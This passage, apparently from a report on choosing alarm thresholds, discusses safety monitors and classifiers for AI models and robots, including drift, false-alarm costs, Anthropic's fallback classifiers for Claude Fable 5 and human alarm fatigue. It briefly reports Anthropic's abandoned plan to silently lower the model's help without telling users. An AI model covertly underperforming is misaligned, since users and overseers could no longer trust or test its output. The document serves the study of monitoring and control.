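On mathematics, the researchers also tried fixing the miss rate instead, and both versions met their targets. Low miss targets led to high false-alarm rates, more so for Claude than for Mistral. Claude made fewer mistakes, and they may have been harder to tell from correct reasoning.

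### Choosing a threshold for an unknown threat

A calibration set can contain only dangers that somebody has thought of. Dang and colleagues tested how much this matters with 24 monitors designed to catch image classifiers' errors, built from three sets of images, two neural networks and four scoring methods. They exposed each monitor to nine threats: three collections of unfamiliar objects, three distortions (brightening, blurring and pixelation) and three kinds of attack that alter an image to fool the network.

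The study treated each of nine threats in turn as the one the monitor would face in use. It set a threshold using each of four calibration sets: ordinary images alone, ordinary images with examples of that threat, ordinary images with the other eight threats, and all of these together. It then tested every threshold on new ordinary images mixed with the threat the monitor was meant to face.

Thresholds performed best when they were chosen using both ordinary images and examples of the threat the monitor would later face. Many published evaluations give monitors the same advantage by choosing settings on part of the test data. Dang and colleagues conclude that such results may not show how a monitor will handle a threat nobody foresaw.

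Adding the other eight threats to the calibration set as general preparation did not help. It made the results worse when the set already contained the coming threat. When the set lacked that threat, ordinary images alone did as well or better, provided that the researchers chose the threshold using the geometric mean of the true-positive rate and the share of safe cases without an alarm. Once the other eight threats were in the set, adding the coming threat made no significant difference, because its examples were too small a part of the total.

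Dang and colleagues explain this with the scores from one example. The eight threats included subtle attacks that caused errors on normal-looking images with low scores, and odd-looking images that the network classified correctly despite high scores. Mixing the threats spread out the scores of both errors and correct answers, so that they no longer resembled those of any single threat. The threshold was then too low or too high, depending on the measure used to choose it.

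The choice of measure could do more harm. The researchers first used F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are real. In 116 of 864 experiments, this led to a threshold that flagged every image. They corrected the problem by balancing the numbers of errors and correct answers in the calibration set.

These findings are based on average rankings across 216 comparisons, so they show which approach tended to do better but not how many more errors it caught. Neither measure accounts for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, so an operator for whom misses are far worse might rank the four calibration sets differently.

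Later work suggests keeping simulated threats separate from ordinary data. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a study of decision-making systems built on language models, sets one threshold on ordinary cases and another on cases with a simulated change, then uses whichever raises more alarms. This method avoids the dilution that Dang and colleagues found and broke the error target least often of the approaches tested. But the simulated cases rarely required the lower threshold, and the researchers noticed the advantage only after seeing the results, so the advantage needs to be confirmed on other kinds of change.

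### Why a monitor can miss its target in use

A measured rate can exceed its target by chance, because the calibration set and the cases in use are both samples. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out that this does not contradict a guarantee about the average. But a large gap suggests drift, meaning that the cases have changed since calibration. For example, the robot monitor flagged 26.5% of successful runs against a target of 5%.

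A small amount of drift can push the miss rate far above a strict target. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of unsafe states, and then a new kind of attack appears that never raises an alarm. If the new attack makes up 5% of unsafe states, the miss rate rises to about 6%. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of unsafe states, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. That distance is 5 percentage points here, so the example is close to the worst case.

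A seemingly harmless change to the prompt can push errors above the limit a threshold was set to maintain. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a system that answers only when its uncertainty is low enough to keep errors within 10%. The error rate was 7.8% with a more formal prompt, but 20.3% at the same threshold with a prompt that asked the model to reason. Choosing a new threshold from a few hundred labelled examples lowered the latter rate to 6.7%.

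Google had a similar experience with Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes small classifiers that read the model's internal activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Classifiers trained on short inputs failed to generalise to the long ones that occur in real use. Training on long inputs cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

For AI agents that use software tools, a change in the tools can make a threshold too high. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) found that thresholds calibrated only on users' prompts or on final answers let too many failures through after such a change. Calibrating on the full record of each run, including the tool calls, worked better. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) recommends measuring how much the cases have changed and choosing a new threshold before the change is large enough to make the monitor miss its target.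 It also warns that a guarantee from one set of tools does not apply to another, even if the monitor happens to perform well there.

### Detecting drift and recalibrating

Drift is hard to notice because labels are rarely available while the monitor is running. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) notes that a classifier's accuracy can fall from 95% to 80% without any visible sign. Leong tested a detector that needs no labels and raises an alarm when the distribution of the latest 100 scores differs too much from that of a stored reference set. It detected about 87% of artificial changes, after 40 inputs on average.

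Most of these changes replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, so the test does not show that the detector would flag a loss of accuracy. The detector also has its own threshold. On varied traffic like a real service's, its false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent until Leong recalibrated it on similar traffic.

When unsafe states are rare, a detector of this kind can hardly pick up the change that matters most, which is unsafe states starting to look safe. If that happened to every unsafe state in the worked example, only 0.1% of the monitor's scores would change, and about nine in ten windows of 100 scores would contain no unsafe state.

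An operator who knows how the mix of cases has changed may not need new labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to weight each calibration case by how much more common its type has become. If long conversations are now twice as common, for example, each one counts twice. Estimating these weights from data is less reliable. In Leong's tests, the estimate failed without warning for three of the four classifiers, giving every case the same weight.

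Another approach is to adjust the threshold continually, lowering it after a miss and raising it slightly after a success. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested this on language models whose inputs changed over time. A fixed threshold exceeded its error target in 15 of 25 set-ups, and an adaptive one in 1. On entirely new datasets, both failed in 14 of 16 runs. The models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new cases, so no threshold could keep errors below the 10% target without rejecting nearly everything.

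An adaptive threshold also depends on someone labelling outcomes. The monitor in the worked example encounters an unsafe state about every 17 hours, and a miss leaves no record unless the harm becomes visible. The operator could label a random sample of checks that raised no alarm, but at a threshold of 2, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about 0.5 missed unsafe states on average. Regularly testing the monitor on known unsafe cases provides evidence much faster, but only about the dangers those cases represent.

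## What does a false alarm cost when the response is automatic?

When software responds to an alarm automatically, the harm from a false alarm is the harm done by responding unnecessarily. An operator can often calculate this from ordinary records, because the response doesn't depend on anyone believing the alarm. The harm varies enormously with the response. Making a robot abandon a task and start again does far more harm than sending a chatbot user's question to a slightly weaker model, so the two responses justify very different thresholds.

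### Restarting a robot from the same moment

Two models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, controlled the simulated robots that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted from saved states. Both models turn camera images and written instructions into arm movements. In the main tests, each model attempted 481 altered versions of ten handling tasks. A run failed if the robot had not finished the task after 220 steps.

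The researchers saved a state every 8 or 10 steps, so they could compare three responses to an alarm at any of those moments:

- Continue: the robot carries on, with small random disturbances to its arm.
- Recover: the robot follows a fixed script of 20 or 30 steps, in which it freezes, sometimes lowers its arm and opens its gripper, then pulls back and resumes the task.
- Reset: the robot abandons the attempt and starts again. The researchers calculated the cost of this response instead of simulating it.

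They restarted each saved moment four times per response, or 16 times if the result was borderline, for a total of 128,340 restarts. To check the method, they replayed 3,000 saved moments with the original settings, and every replay reproduced the original movements exactly.

The restarts show how long a failing run can still be recovered. The recoverable window closes at the last saved moment from which the robot has an estimated chance of at least 50% of finishing in the remaining steps. When the robot simply continued, 14 of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failures had such a moment, and the window typically closed at step 44. With the recovery script, 33 of the 66 had one, and the window typically closed at step 64.

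The script did not always help. For π0.5, 25 of 55 failures were recoverable with either response, but the recovery window typically closed at step 70 with the script and at step 90 without it. When the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its movements, the script reduced recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87. So the time available after an alarm depends on the response as well as the danger.

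Most alarms came after the window in which the robot could still save the run by continuing. One monitor, which counts how long the robot's hand has gone without moving more than a centimetre between checks, raised its alarm at step 133 on average in OpenVLA-OFT's failures. But an alarm at a random moment would also have come after the window closed in about 73% of recoverable failures. Much of the lateness is therefore due to how early the window closes.

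### The break-even false-alarm rate

A reset can still be useful after the window has closed, because it cuts short a run that can no longer succeed. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many false alarms a monitor can raise before it costs more than never intervening. They measured cost in resets and set the cost of each step so that a typical successful run costs 0.1 resets.

Without a monitor, a failing robot runs until step 220 and then needs a reset anyway, so catching the failure early saves only the remaining steps. A false alarm adds a reset that nobody needed, and the robot must do the task again. In the notation of the expected-cost rule, where b is the share of runs that fail and T the share of failures that raise an alarm, the formula is:

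break-even false-alarm rate = [b / (1 − b)] × T × M / A

M is what an alarm saves on a failing run, and A is what a false alarm adds to a successful one:

M = cost per step × steps left in the failing run

A = 1 + cost of completing a task afresh − cost per step × steps left in the successful run

The 1 in the second line represents the unnecessary reset. The last term accounts for the rest of the interrupted run, which the robot no longer has to complete after a false alarm. The table gives the values for OpenVLA-OFT and the monitor that detects a stationary hand.

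| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of runs that fail (b) | 13.7% |
| Share of failures that raise an alarm (T) | 87.9% |
| Cost per step | 0.00103 resets |
| Steps left when an alarm stops a failing run | 87 |
| Steps left when a false alarm stops a successful run | 54 |
| Cost of completing a task afresh | 0.297 resets |
| Saving per failure caught (M) | 0.090 resets |
| Cost per false alarm (A) | 1.24 resets |
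| **Break-even false-alarm rate** | **1.01%** |

A false alarm here is about 14 times as bad as a miss, whereas people usually assume that a safety monitor's misses are worse. The researchers set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%, which was already too high, and the rate on new runs was 7.25%. Using the monitor raised the number of resets per completed task by 0.0835, or 28%, compared with never intervening. For π0.5, the monitor would break even at a false-alarm rate of 0.45%, but the actual rate was 7.04%.

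About two-thirds of the monitor's alarms on OpenVLA-OFT were real, a far higher share than for most monitors of rare dangers. But given the relative harm of false alarms and missed warnings here, about 93% would have to be real for the alarms to help overall.

Even a detector that identified every failure at the first step would need a low false-alarm rate to be worth using. It would save all 220 steps, or 0.227 resets per failure, but its break-even false-alarm rate would be only 2.8% to 3.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% for π0.5, depending on when the false alarms came and how long the interrupted runs would have lasted.

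The researchers tested four kinds of monitor, and none was shown to reduce costs in the main tests. One that measured disagreement between π0.5's possible movements had a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, which might have been just low enough for an ideal detector to be worth using, but it missed some failures and caught others late. When the researchers then chose new thresholds to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response had a threshold so high that the monitor raised no alarms on new runs.

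Resetting after an alarm can be worthwhile when failures are common. In one test with a weakened robot that failed 34% of the time, a monitor modelled on SAFE, the learned failure detector described earlier, saved 0.043 resets per completed task. At that failure rate, b / (1 − b) is more than three times as large as in the main test, and the highest tolerable false-alarm rate rises in proportion.

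The usual measures of detection mostly did not reveal these losses. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied five measures of accuracy and timing to 15 combinations of monitor and test data, and the monitors passed 61 of the 75 tests. Yet none of the 15 was shown to produce smaller losses than never intervening. This mismatch arose partly because every failed run lasted 220 steps, so a score that merely counted steps separated failures from successes perfectly, but only when it was too late to prevent the failures.

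When the same alarms triggered the recovery script instead of the reset, the monitors' extra cost fell to between a third and a thirteenth of what it had been. This was still not enough to show a saving in the main tests.

### What the robot calculation leaves out

The calculation includes only time and resets. Every failure was a simulated robot running out of time, so nothing broke and no one was hurt. The calculation therefore doesn't show that robots in general should keep going when a monitor detects trouble.

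A small amount of damage would change the result. The same monitor, with its false-alarm rate of 7.25%, would break even if each of OpenVLA-OFT's failures also caused damage equivalent to 0.6 resets and stopping at the alarm prevented that damage. If a failure could injure someone, the harm would be many times worse than a reset, which would justify a much lower threshold, provided the alarm came before the injury.

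False alarms could be more disruptive on real hardware, where a person might need to put objects back after a reset, or the robot might drop something when it stops. The calculation also assumes that each new attempt is a random draw from all the tasks. If a robot fails because one arrangement of objects is hard, it may well fail again after the reset, which makes the reset less useful.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues repeated the calculation with the time of a typical successful run valued at 0.05 to 0.5 resets. The monitor did worse than never intervening throughout that range.

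### Claude Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic chose a much lower threshold when it launched its AI model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Smaller AI systems, called classifiers, checked requests and answers for signs of misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. If a classifier raised an alarm, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice.

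Anthropic deliberately set these classifiers to catch requests that were probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a "safety margin", meaning that a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid an alarm. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and at first blocked almost everything in biology.

Anthropic's safety margin was wide enough to block even ordinary security work. The company sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes, from prohibited to benign. The second safest class includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding weaknesses that other tools can already find. Anthropic did not consider these requests highly concerning, but it blocked a large fraction of them so that fewer dangerous requests would get through.

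Anthropic used broad classifiers because of the harm a miss could do. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic judged that without any safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The broad classifiers let everyone else use it in the meantime.

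According to the launch announcement, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes real alarms and counts sessions instead of requests, so it is not a false-alarm rate. It also averages over people with very different needs. A biologist might have seen an alarm in almost every session, while someone who used the model to edit letters might never have seen one.

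The alarm rate varied widely across independent tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw the weaker model take over on about 8% of the tasks in its general index and about 35% of those in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents. Another company, Vals AI, found that nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions triggered a refusal. These tests contain more science than ordinary use does, so their rates do not contradict Anthropic's.

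Users complained about alarms that seemed absurd. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was sent to the weaker model, although the same question soon worked normally. At the end of June, Anthropic introduced a cybersecurity classifier and acknowledged that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. it-daily's *False Positives* describes programmers whose requests went to the weaker model because their files contained words such as "unsafe" or "hook", and cases in which the programmer had only asked to find unused lines of code.

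The founder of a company that directs requests to different AI models told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). One more false alarm may make little difference to an occasional user but persuade a frustrated one to leave, so the total harm depends on more than the number of false alarms.

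### Why a cheap fallback can justify a low threshold

After a false alarm on Fable 5, the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead, and the difference is often small. In Vals AI's test on a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the classifiers had blocked, and 56% when each blocked question counted as a failure, as it would after a refusal. These scores imply that Opus 4.8 answered at least 84% of the blocked questions correctly.

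The best threshold therefore depends on the response. If a refusal is ten times as bad for the user as a weaker answer, then under the expected-cost rule the best threshold for the monitor in the worked example is 1.15 higher for refusals than for fallbacks. At the launch, Anthropic called a fallback a far better experience than an outright refusal.

In the robot example, a reset is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is about 93% or more. Falling back to a weaker model can be worthwhile even when the chance of harm is tiny. If a successful misuse is a million times as bad as an unnecessary fallback, the break-even probability is about one in a million. Anthropic has not published how much worse it considers a miss than an unnecessary fallback, but deliberately blocking requests that are probably harmless makes sense only if a miss is much worse.

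Customers could avoid most of the financial cost too. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that Anthropic did not charge for input that its classifiers blocked before the model had written anything, and that Anthropic charged 10% of the normal price for the input when Opus 4.8 took over.

But the fallback was not automatic for developers who built Fable 5 into their own software. They had to request it each time they called the model, or an alarm would give the user a refusal. After one alarm, the rest of a conversation could also stay with the weaker model, because the text that triggered the alarm was still in the history. A false alarm early in a long conversation could therefore affect many answers.

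The fallback must also be of little use to an attacker. A stronger fallback model makes false alarms less disruptive for legitimate users, but it may make real alarms less useful because the attacker still gets an answer. By August, biology requests were going to a newer model, Opus 5, which Anthropic described as capable but less able than Fable 5 to assist a malicious user.

For people working in biology, the weaker model was a poor substitute. Anthropic conceded in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, where the company hopes AI will do the most good. Such losses are hard to see in an average over all users, because most people lose almost nothing while a few lose most of the model's value. The operator can account for them by estimating the harm from false alarms separately for each group.

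A response that users cannot see makes false alarms worse. Anthropic first planned to reduce the quality of Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models without telling the user. Researchers objected that they could not trust or test a model that might silently perform worse. Anthropic soon switched to a visible fallback, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff". The change, which did not require a different threshold, let people who triggered a false alarm know that they got a weaker answer, so they could rephrase the request or use another model.

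### A new threshold or a better detector?

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. It had rewritten the rules for which requests the classifier should block, with advice from experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Questions about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology would now usually reach Fable 5. Requests involving virology, toxicology or the design of molecules would still go to the weaker model.

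An 85% cut could come from a higher threshold, a better detector or a narrower definition of what to block. Anthropic describes some of each: the boundary moved to allow more harmless requests, the classifier got better at telling harmless requests from ones with both harmful and harmless uses, and the new rules spell out permitted uses in detail.

The difference matters because a higher threshold alone would let more dangerous requests through. Suppose a classifier with a d′ of 2 catches 95% of dangerous requests and flags 36% of harmless ones. If its threshold were raised until it flagged 85% fewer harmless requests, it would catch only about 65% of dangerous ones. To still catch 95% at that lower false-alarm rate, it would need a d′ of about 3.25.

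The problem remains even with a much better classifier. With a d′ of 4 and a threshold that catches 99.9% of dangerous requests, the same 85% cut in false alarms would lower that share to 98.1%, which means 19 times as many misses.

Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests and on research with both harmful and harmless uses. It has not published miss rates, so readers can't tell how many more of these requests, if any, the new classifier misses than the old one. To find out, Anthropic would need to run both classifiers on the same dangerous and harmless requests and report both error rates for each. It would then need to raise the old classifier's threshold until its false-alarm rate matched the new one's. If the new classifier still caught more dangerous requests, it would be the better detector at that false-alarm rate.

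The dangerous requests in such a test should include ones that look like ordinary research. Anthropic expects sophisticated attackers to disguise their work this way, and a classifier that has learned to allow more ordinary research might miss these requests first. The test would also need at least 300 of them to show a miss rate below 1%.

Both classifiers would need to be judged by the same definition of a dangerous request. Anthropic counts an alarm as false when the classifier flags a use it is not meant to block. By that definition, blocking a vaccine researcher's question about a virus is correct, even if the researcher means no harm. If Anthropic later decided to allow such questions, the same alarms would count as false, even though the classifier had not changed.

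Later cybersecurity figures could also reflect either a better detector or a higher threshold. In September, Axios reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic wrote that it had chosen a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, Fable 5's successor, because the new model was more capable, and that the safeguards still produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. If the margin was wider than Fable 5's, and the requests and definitions were similar, the detector must have improved, because lowering the same detector's threshold can only add false alarms. If "wider" meant only wider than for less capable models, a higher threshold than Fable 5's could also explain the result.

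### When no threshold is good enough

In November 2026, Anthropic held back some of its most advanced models, an option it had rejected for Fable 5. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company had postponed their general release until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse met a higher standard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that AI companies needed to slow down enough to build the technology safely.

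The expected-cost rule can find the best threshold for a released model, but releasing the model may still do more harm than good. If a more capable model makes each miss more harmful, the operator can lower the threshold, but the added false alarms eventually cancel out the benefit of the release. The monitor in the worked example would have to flag about 86% of harmless requests to catch 99.9% of dangerous ones. If flagged requests fell back to the older model, most users would be talking to that model most of the time, and releasing the new one would do them little good.

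Holding a model back has the same effect as setting the threshold so low that every request raises an alarm. It prevents misuse by the public but denies everyone the benefit of the model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays". A better detector could reduce that cost by allowing a usable threshold.

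Anthropic has not said publicly how much better the detector must be. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 only three weeks before the announcement and that the company alone decides when its safety work is ready. If Anthropic published a target miss rate and a limit on false alarms, outsiders could check whether the filters had met the standard or the company had changed its mind about the risk.

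## Do people stop responding when most alarms are false?

After enough false alarms, people tend to respond more slowly or less often. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and hospital researchers call it alarm fatigue. If the effect is strong enough, lowering the threshold can leave more dangers without a response, even though the monitor raises more alarms. This doesn't apply to automatic systems, which respond the same way however many earlier alarms were false.

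### Compliance and reliance

In an experiment reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), people only partly adjusted to the quality of the warnings and kept responding to worthless ones until the end. Meyer then suggested distinguishing two ways people can depend on a monitor. Compliance means acting when it raises an alarm, and reliance means leaving things alone while it is silent.

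False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and misses should mainly reduce reliance. Someone who knows that a monitor misses dangers has to keep watching the raw data, which takes attention away from other work. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators’ adaptation to imperfect automation*, studied this with 65 engineering students who did three tasks at once in a flight simulation. Most of them had an alarm for engine faults that never gave a false alarm but missed between 6% and 31% of faults, depending on the group. Even with the worst alarm, students and alarm together detected more faults than students without one. But students with this alarm spent more effort watching the engine gauges and did worse on another task.

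People can also rely too much on a monitor. Onnasch and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people with a highly reliable monitor noticed fewer of the failures it missed than people with a less reliable one did.

Lowering the threshold should therefore increase reliance and reduce compliance. When danger is rare, people will mostly notice the change in the alarms. In the worked example, lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 raises the share of silent checks that are safe only from 99.92% to 99.95%, but the share of alarms that are real falls from 11% to 2.2%, and false alarms rise from about 2 a day to 33.

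False alarms can reduce people's trust in a monitor's silence as well as in its alarms. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found that false alarms left trust in silence intact, but they cite other experiments in which false alarms damaged both kinds of trust.

### Matching the odds, or ignoring the alarms

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, paid people to do a tracking task accurately while responding quickly to warnings. People responded quickly when a large share of the warnings was real and mostly slowly when a small share was. At intermediate shares, their response times formed a fast cluster and a slow one. According to Manzey and colleagues, most responses were fast when at least 39% of warnings were real, and most were slow at 25%, the lowest share tested.

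Getty and colleagues judged these strategies close to optimal given the experiment's bonuses and penalties. Responding slowly to a doubtful warning was therefore a sensible use of time, at least in this experiment, and not a lapse of attention.

People don't always respond to alarms sensibly. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of real alarms, which is called probability matching. The other 10% responded to either all the alarms or none. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, the dissertation behind the article, Bliss (1993) reported that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task made only a modest difference.

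Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell real alarms from false ones. If 30% of alarms are real and a person responds to 30% of all alarms at random, 58% of their decisions will be right. Ignoring every alarm would be right 70% of the time, although it would miss every danger.

Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range in Berlin. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, calculating and ordering supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. The system caught 80% of faulty containers and raised false alarms on 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the share of alarms that were real from 10% to 90% by changing how many containers were faulty. The students practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each mistake, and then saw the system's actual record. They could not check whether an alarm was real.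 The table shows what they did in the last 100 trials.

| Share of alarms that were real | Students | Ignored at least 90% of alarms | Responded to some | Responded to at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 30% | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 50% | 12 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 70% or 90% | 21 | 0 | 5 | 16 |

When half of the alarms or fewer were real, average response rates almost perfectly matched the percentage of alarms that were real, a pattern called probability matching, but these averages combined people who ignored nearly every alarm with people who responded often. Those who responded to some alarms usually did so more often than matching would predict. For example, when 50% of alarms were real, they responded to 66%. When fewer than 40% were real, 12 of 23 students ignored nearly every alarm.

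Here, the students' responses depended on how often the alarms were right, not on how many there were. The system raised an alarm on about 42 of every 100 containers in the 10% group and about 72 in the 90% group, so the students who ignored the most alarms also received the fewest.

The scoring also affected how students responded. They gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, whether they missed a real event or responded to a false alarm. Under the expected-cost rule, they should therefore have responded only if an alarm was more likely real than false. Students who ignored alarms that were real 10% or 30% of the time were following that rule. Students in the groups with less reliable alarms also completed more supply orders. If a miss had lost 40 points, then under the same rule they should have responded even to the alarms that were real 10% of the time.

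### When people can check an alarm

The cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared when Manzey and colleagues let people check whether an alarm was real. In their second experiment, 80 students could look up the true state of a container. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order supplies. Checking was still the most common response in every group except the one where 90% of alarms were real. Even when 90% of alarms were false, nobody ignored nearly all of them.

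As a result, students made better decisions when the alarms were less reliable. They made the right choice after 98% of alarms when only 10% were real, compared with 87% when 90% were real. With the more reliable alarms, many students acted without checking and accepted the occasional mistake. They were much less willing to accept a 10% risk of a miss, although a miss lost them no more points than acting on a false alarm.

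Checking alarms reduced the number of orders students placed. The three groups with the least reliable alarms placed about 61 on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Most of their checks only confirmed that an alarm was false.

A third experiment almost doubled the time needed for a check, to about 14 seconds, but this made little difference. Only 3 of 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms. In the fourth experiment, students also had to replace coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order, and this had a larger effect. When only 10% of alarms were real, students ignored most alarms, and 3 of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90%. When 30% were real, checking was still the most common response.

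The time a check takes therefore seems to matter less than how much else a person has to do. But the checks in these experiments always revealed the truth. Manzey and colleagues note that we don't know how well people would keep checking if the results were often unclear.

### A higher threshold with fewer misses

A later experiment in the same Berlin laboratory compared thresholds directly. It used the same supply orders and container checks, with a d′ of 1.7 and a base rate of 30%. The researchers randomly assigned 60 students to four alarm systems: one with a low threshold, one with a high threshold, and two that graded their alarms by how likely danger was. The students could not check the alarms, and each wrong decision, whether a miss or a false alarm, lost two points. After 100 practice trials with feedback, the students saw how often the system had been right and wrong. They then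 did 100 trials while also ordering supplies.

The researchers reported the shares of real alarms. The other figures in the table follow from those shares, the d′ and the base rate.

| For 100 containers, 30 of them faulty | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that are real | 43% | 69% |
| Faulty containers that raise an alarm | 29 | 22 |
| False alarms | 38 | 10 |

On its own, the high-threshold machine missed about 8 faulty containers, while the low-threshold machine missed about 1. But person and machine together missed significantly fewer with the high threshold than with any of the other three systems. They were also best at telling faulty containers from good ones. The differences in false alarms were not quite statistically significant, and supply orders were about the same in all groups.

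The students' responses explain this result. Most students with the low threshold responded to some alarms and ignored others. With the high threshold, every student had the same number of misses and the same number of false alarms, as they would if they all followed the machine.

If a danger is only dealt with when the machine raises an alarm and the person responds to it, then:

team detection = true-positive rate × response rate

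Suppose people cannot tell real alarms from false ones, and the share of alarms they respond to equals the share that are real. The team would then detect about 0.97 × 0.43 = 42% of faulty containers with the low threshold and 0.74 × 0.69 = 51% with the high one. In the actual experiment, students with the high threshold responded to all alarms, so their teams caught about 74% of faulty containers. Students with the low threshold would have had to respond to at least 76% of real alarms to catch as many.

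A lower threshold therefore improves team detection only if the true-positive rate rises by a larger factor than the response rate falls. In this experiment, the low threshold raised the true-positive rate by a factor of about 1.3. A drop in the response rate from 100% to 76% would cancel that gain.

### How far the result extends

The equal penalties probably affected the result a great deal. With the low threshold, responding to every alarm would lead to about 39 mistakes in 100 trials and ignoring every alarm would lead to 30, so students who cared about their pay had a reason to ignore alarms. With the high threshold, responding to every alarm would lead to only about 18 mistakes, so they had a reason to respond.

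If people responded to every alarm, the low threshold would be better whenever a miss was at least about four times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, it would be worth responding to any alarm with at least a 20% chance of being real, and 43% is well above that. People who understood this might respond to nearly all the alarms, and then the low threshold would be better, but the experiment did not test whether they would respond this way.

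The students were also not experienced operators, each group had only about 15 of them, and a base rate of 30% is far higher than in most safety work. Manzey and colleagues' earlier results suggest that the students would have ignored fewer alarms if they could have checked them. The experiment shows that a lower threshold can make people and machine together miss more dangers, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

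The result is much worse when dangers are rare. Suppose the person responding to the monitor in the worked example responded to alarms only as often as alarms were real. At a threshold of 2, the monitor catches 5 of the 10 unsafe states, but the person would respond to only about 2% of alarms, so the team would deal with about 0.1 unsafe states on average. Even at the best threshold for such a person, about 3, the team would deal with fewer than 0.2. No threshold makes the monitor useful to someone who responds this way, so the operator would have to change how people respond, for example by making alarms easy to check.

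In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) used a mathematical model to show more generally that the threshold designers usually choose, which gives the machine the best error rates on its own, is not the best one for the person and machine together. In the model, an alarm tells the person to look at the evidence and judge it independently. The person and the machine both see noisy data, and they share some of the noise, so they tend to make some of the same mistakes. Sorkin and Woods found that designers could improve the pair's performance considerably by taking the person's workload into account.

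Designers have another reason to prefer a low threshold. They may get the blame if the machine misses a danger, but if an overworked operator ignores its alarm, the blame may fall on the operator instead. Someone comparing two thresholds should still count both outcomes as misses.

### Pilots who did better with a lower threshold

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, found that a lower threshold helped. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, a task similar to flying, while a small display showed nearby aircraft. An alert warned them if another aircraft seemed likely to come within three miles. Twelve pilots used a threshold that produced equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and another 12 used a lower one that produced four false alarms for each miss.

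The pilots with the lower threshold were much better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic, with a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89. Their tracking errors were also about 11% smaller. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that these pilots relied more on the alarm's silence, so they could spend less time watching the traffic display. They did show some signs of the cry-wolf effect, such as responding about a second more slowly when the tracking task was easy.

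These results are compatible with the Berlin experiments. About 70% of the pilots' alerts were real even at the lower threshold, and Manzey and colleagues found that most people respond to nearly all alarms when that share are real. The pilots could also look at the traffic themselves. Lowering the threshold therefore reduced misses without making most alerts false. Wickens and Colcombe warn against expecting the same benefit where dangers are so rare that most alerts are false.

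The size of the improvement remains unexplained. The two alert systems had nearly the same d′ (1.33 and 1.54 for the simple alerts), so a better detector is unlikely to account for it. A different small group of pilots used each threshold, so the comparison is less certain than if the same pilots had used both.

### Air traffic controllers

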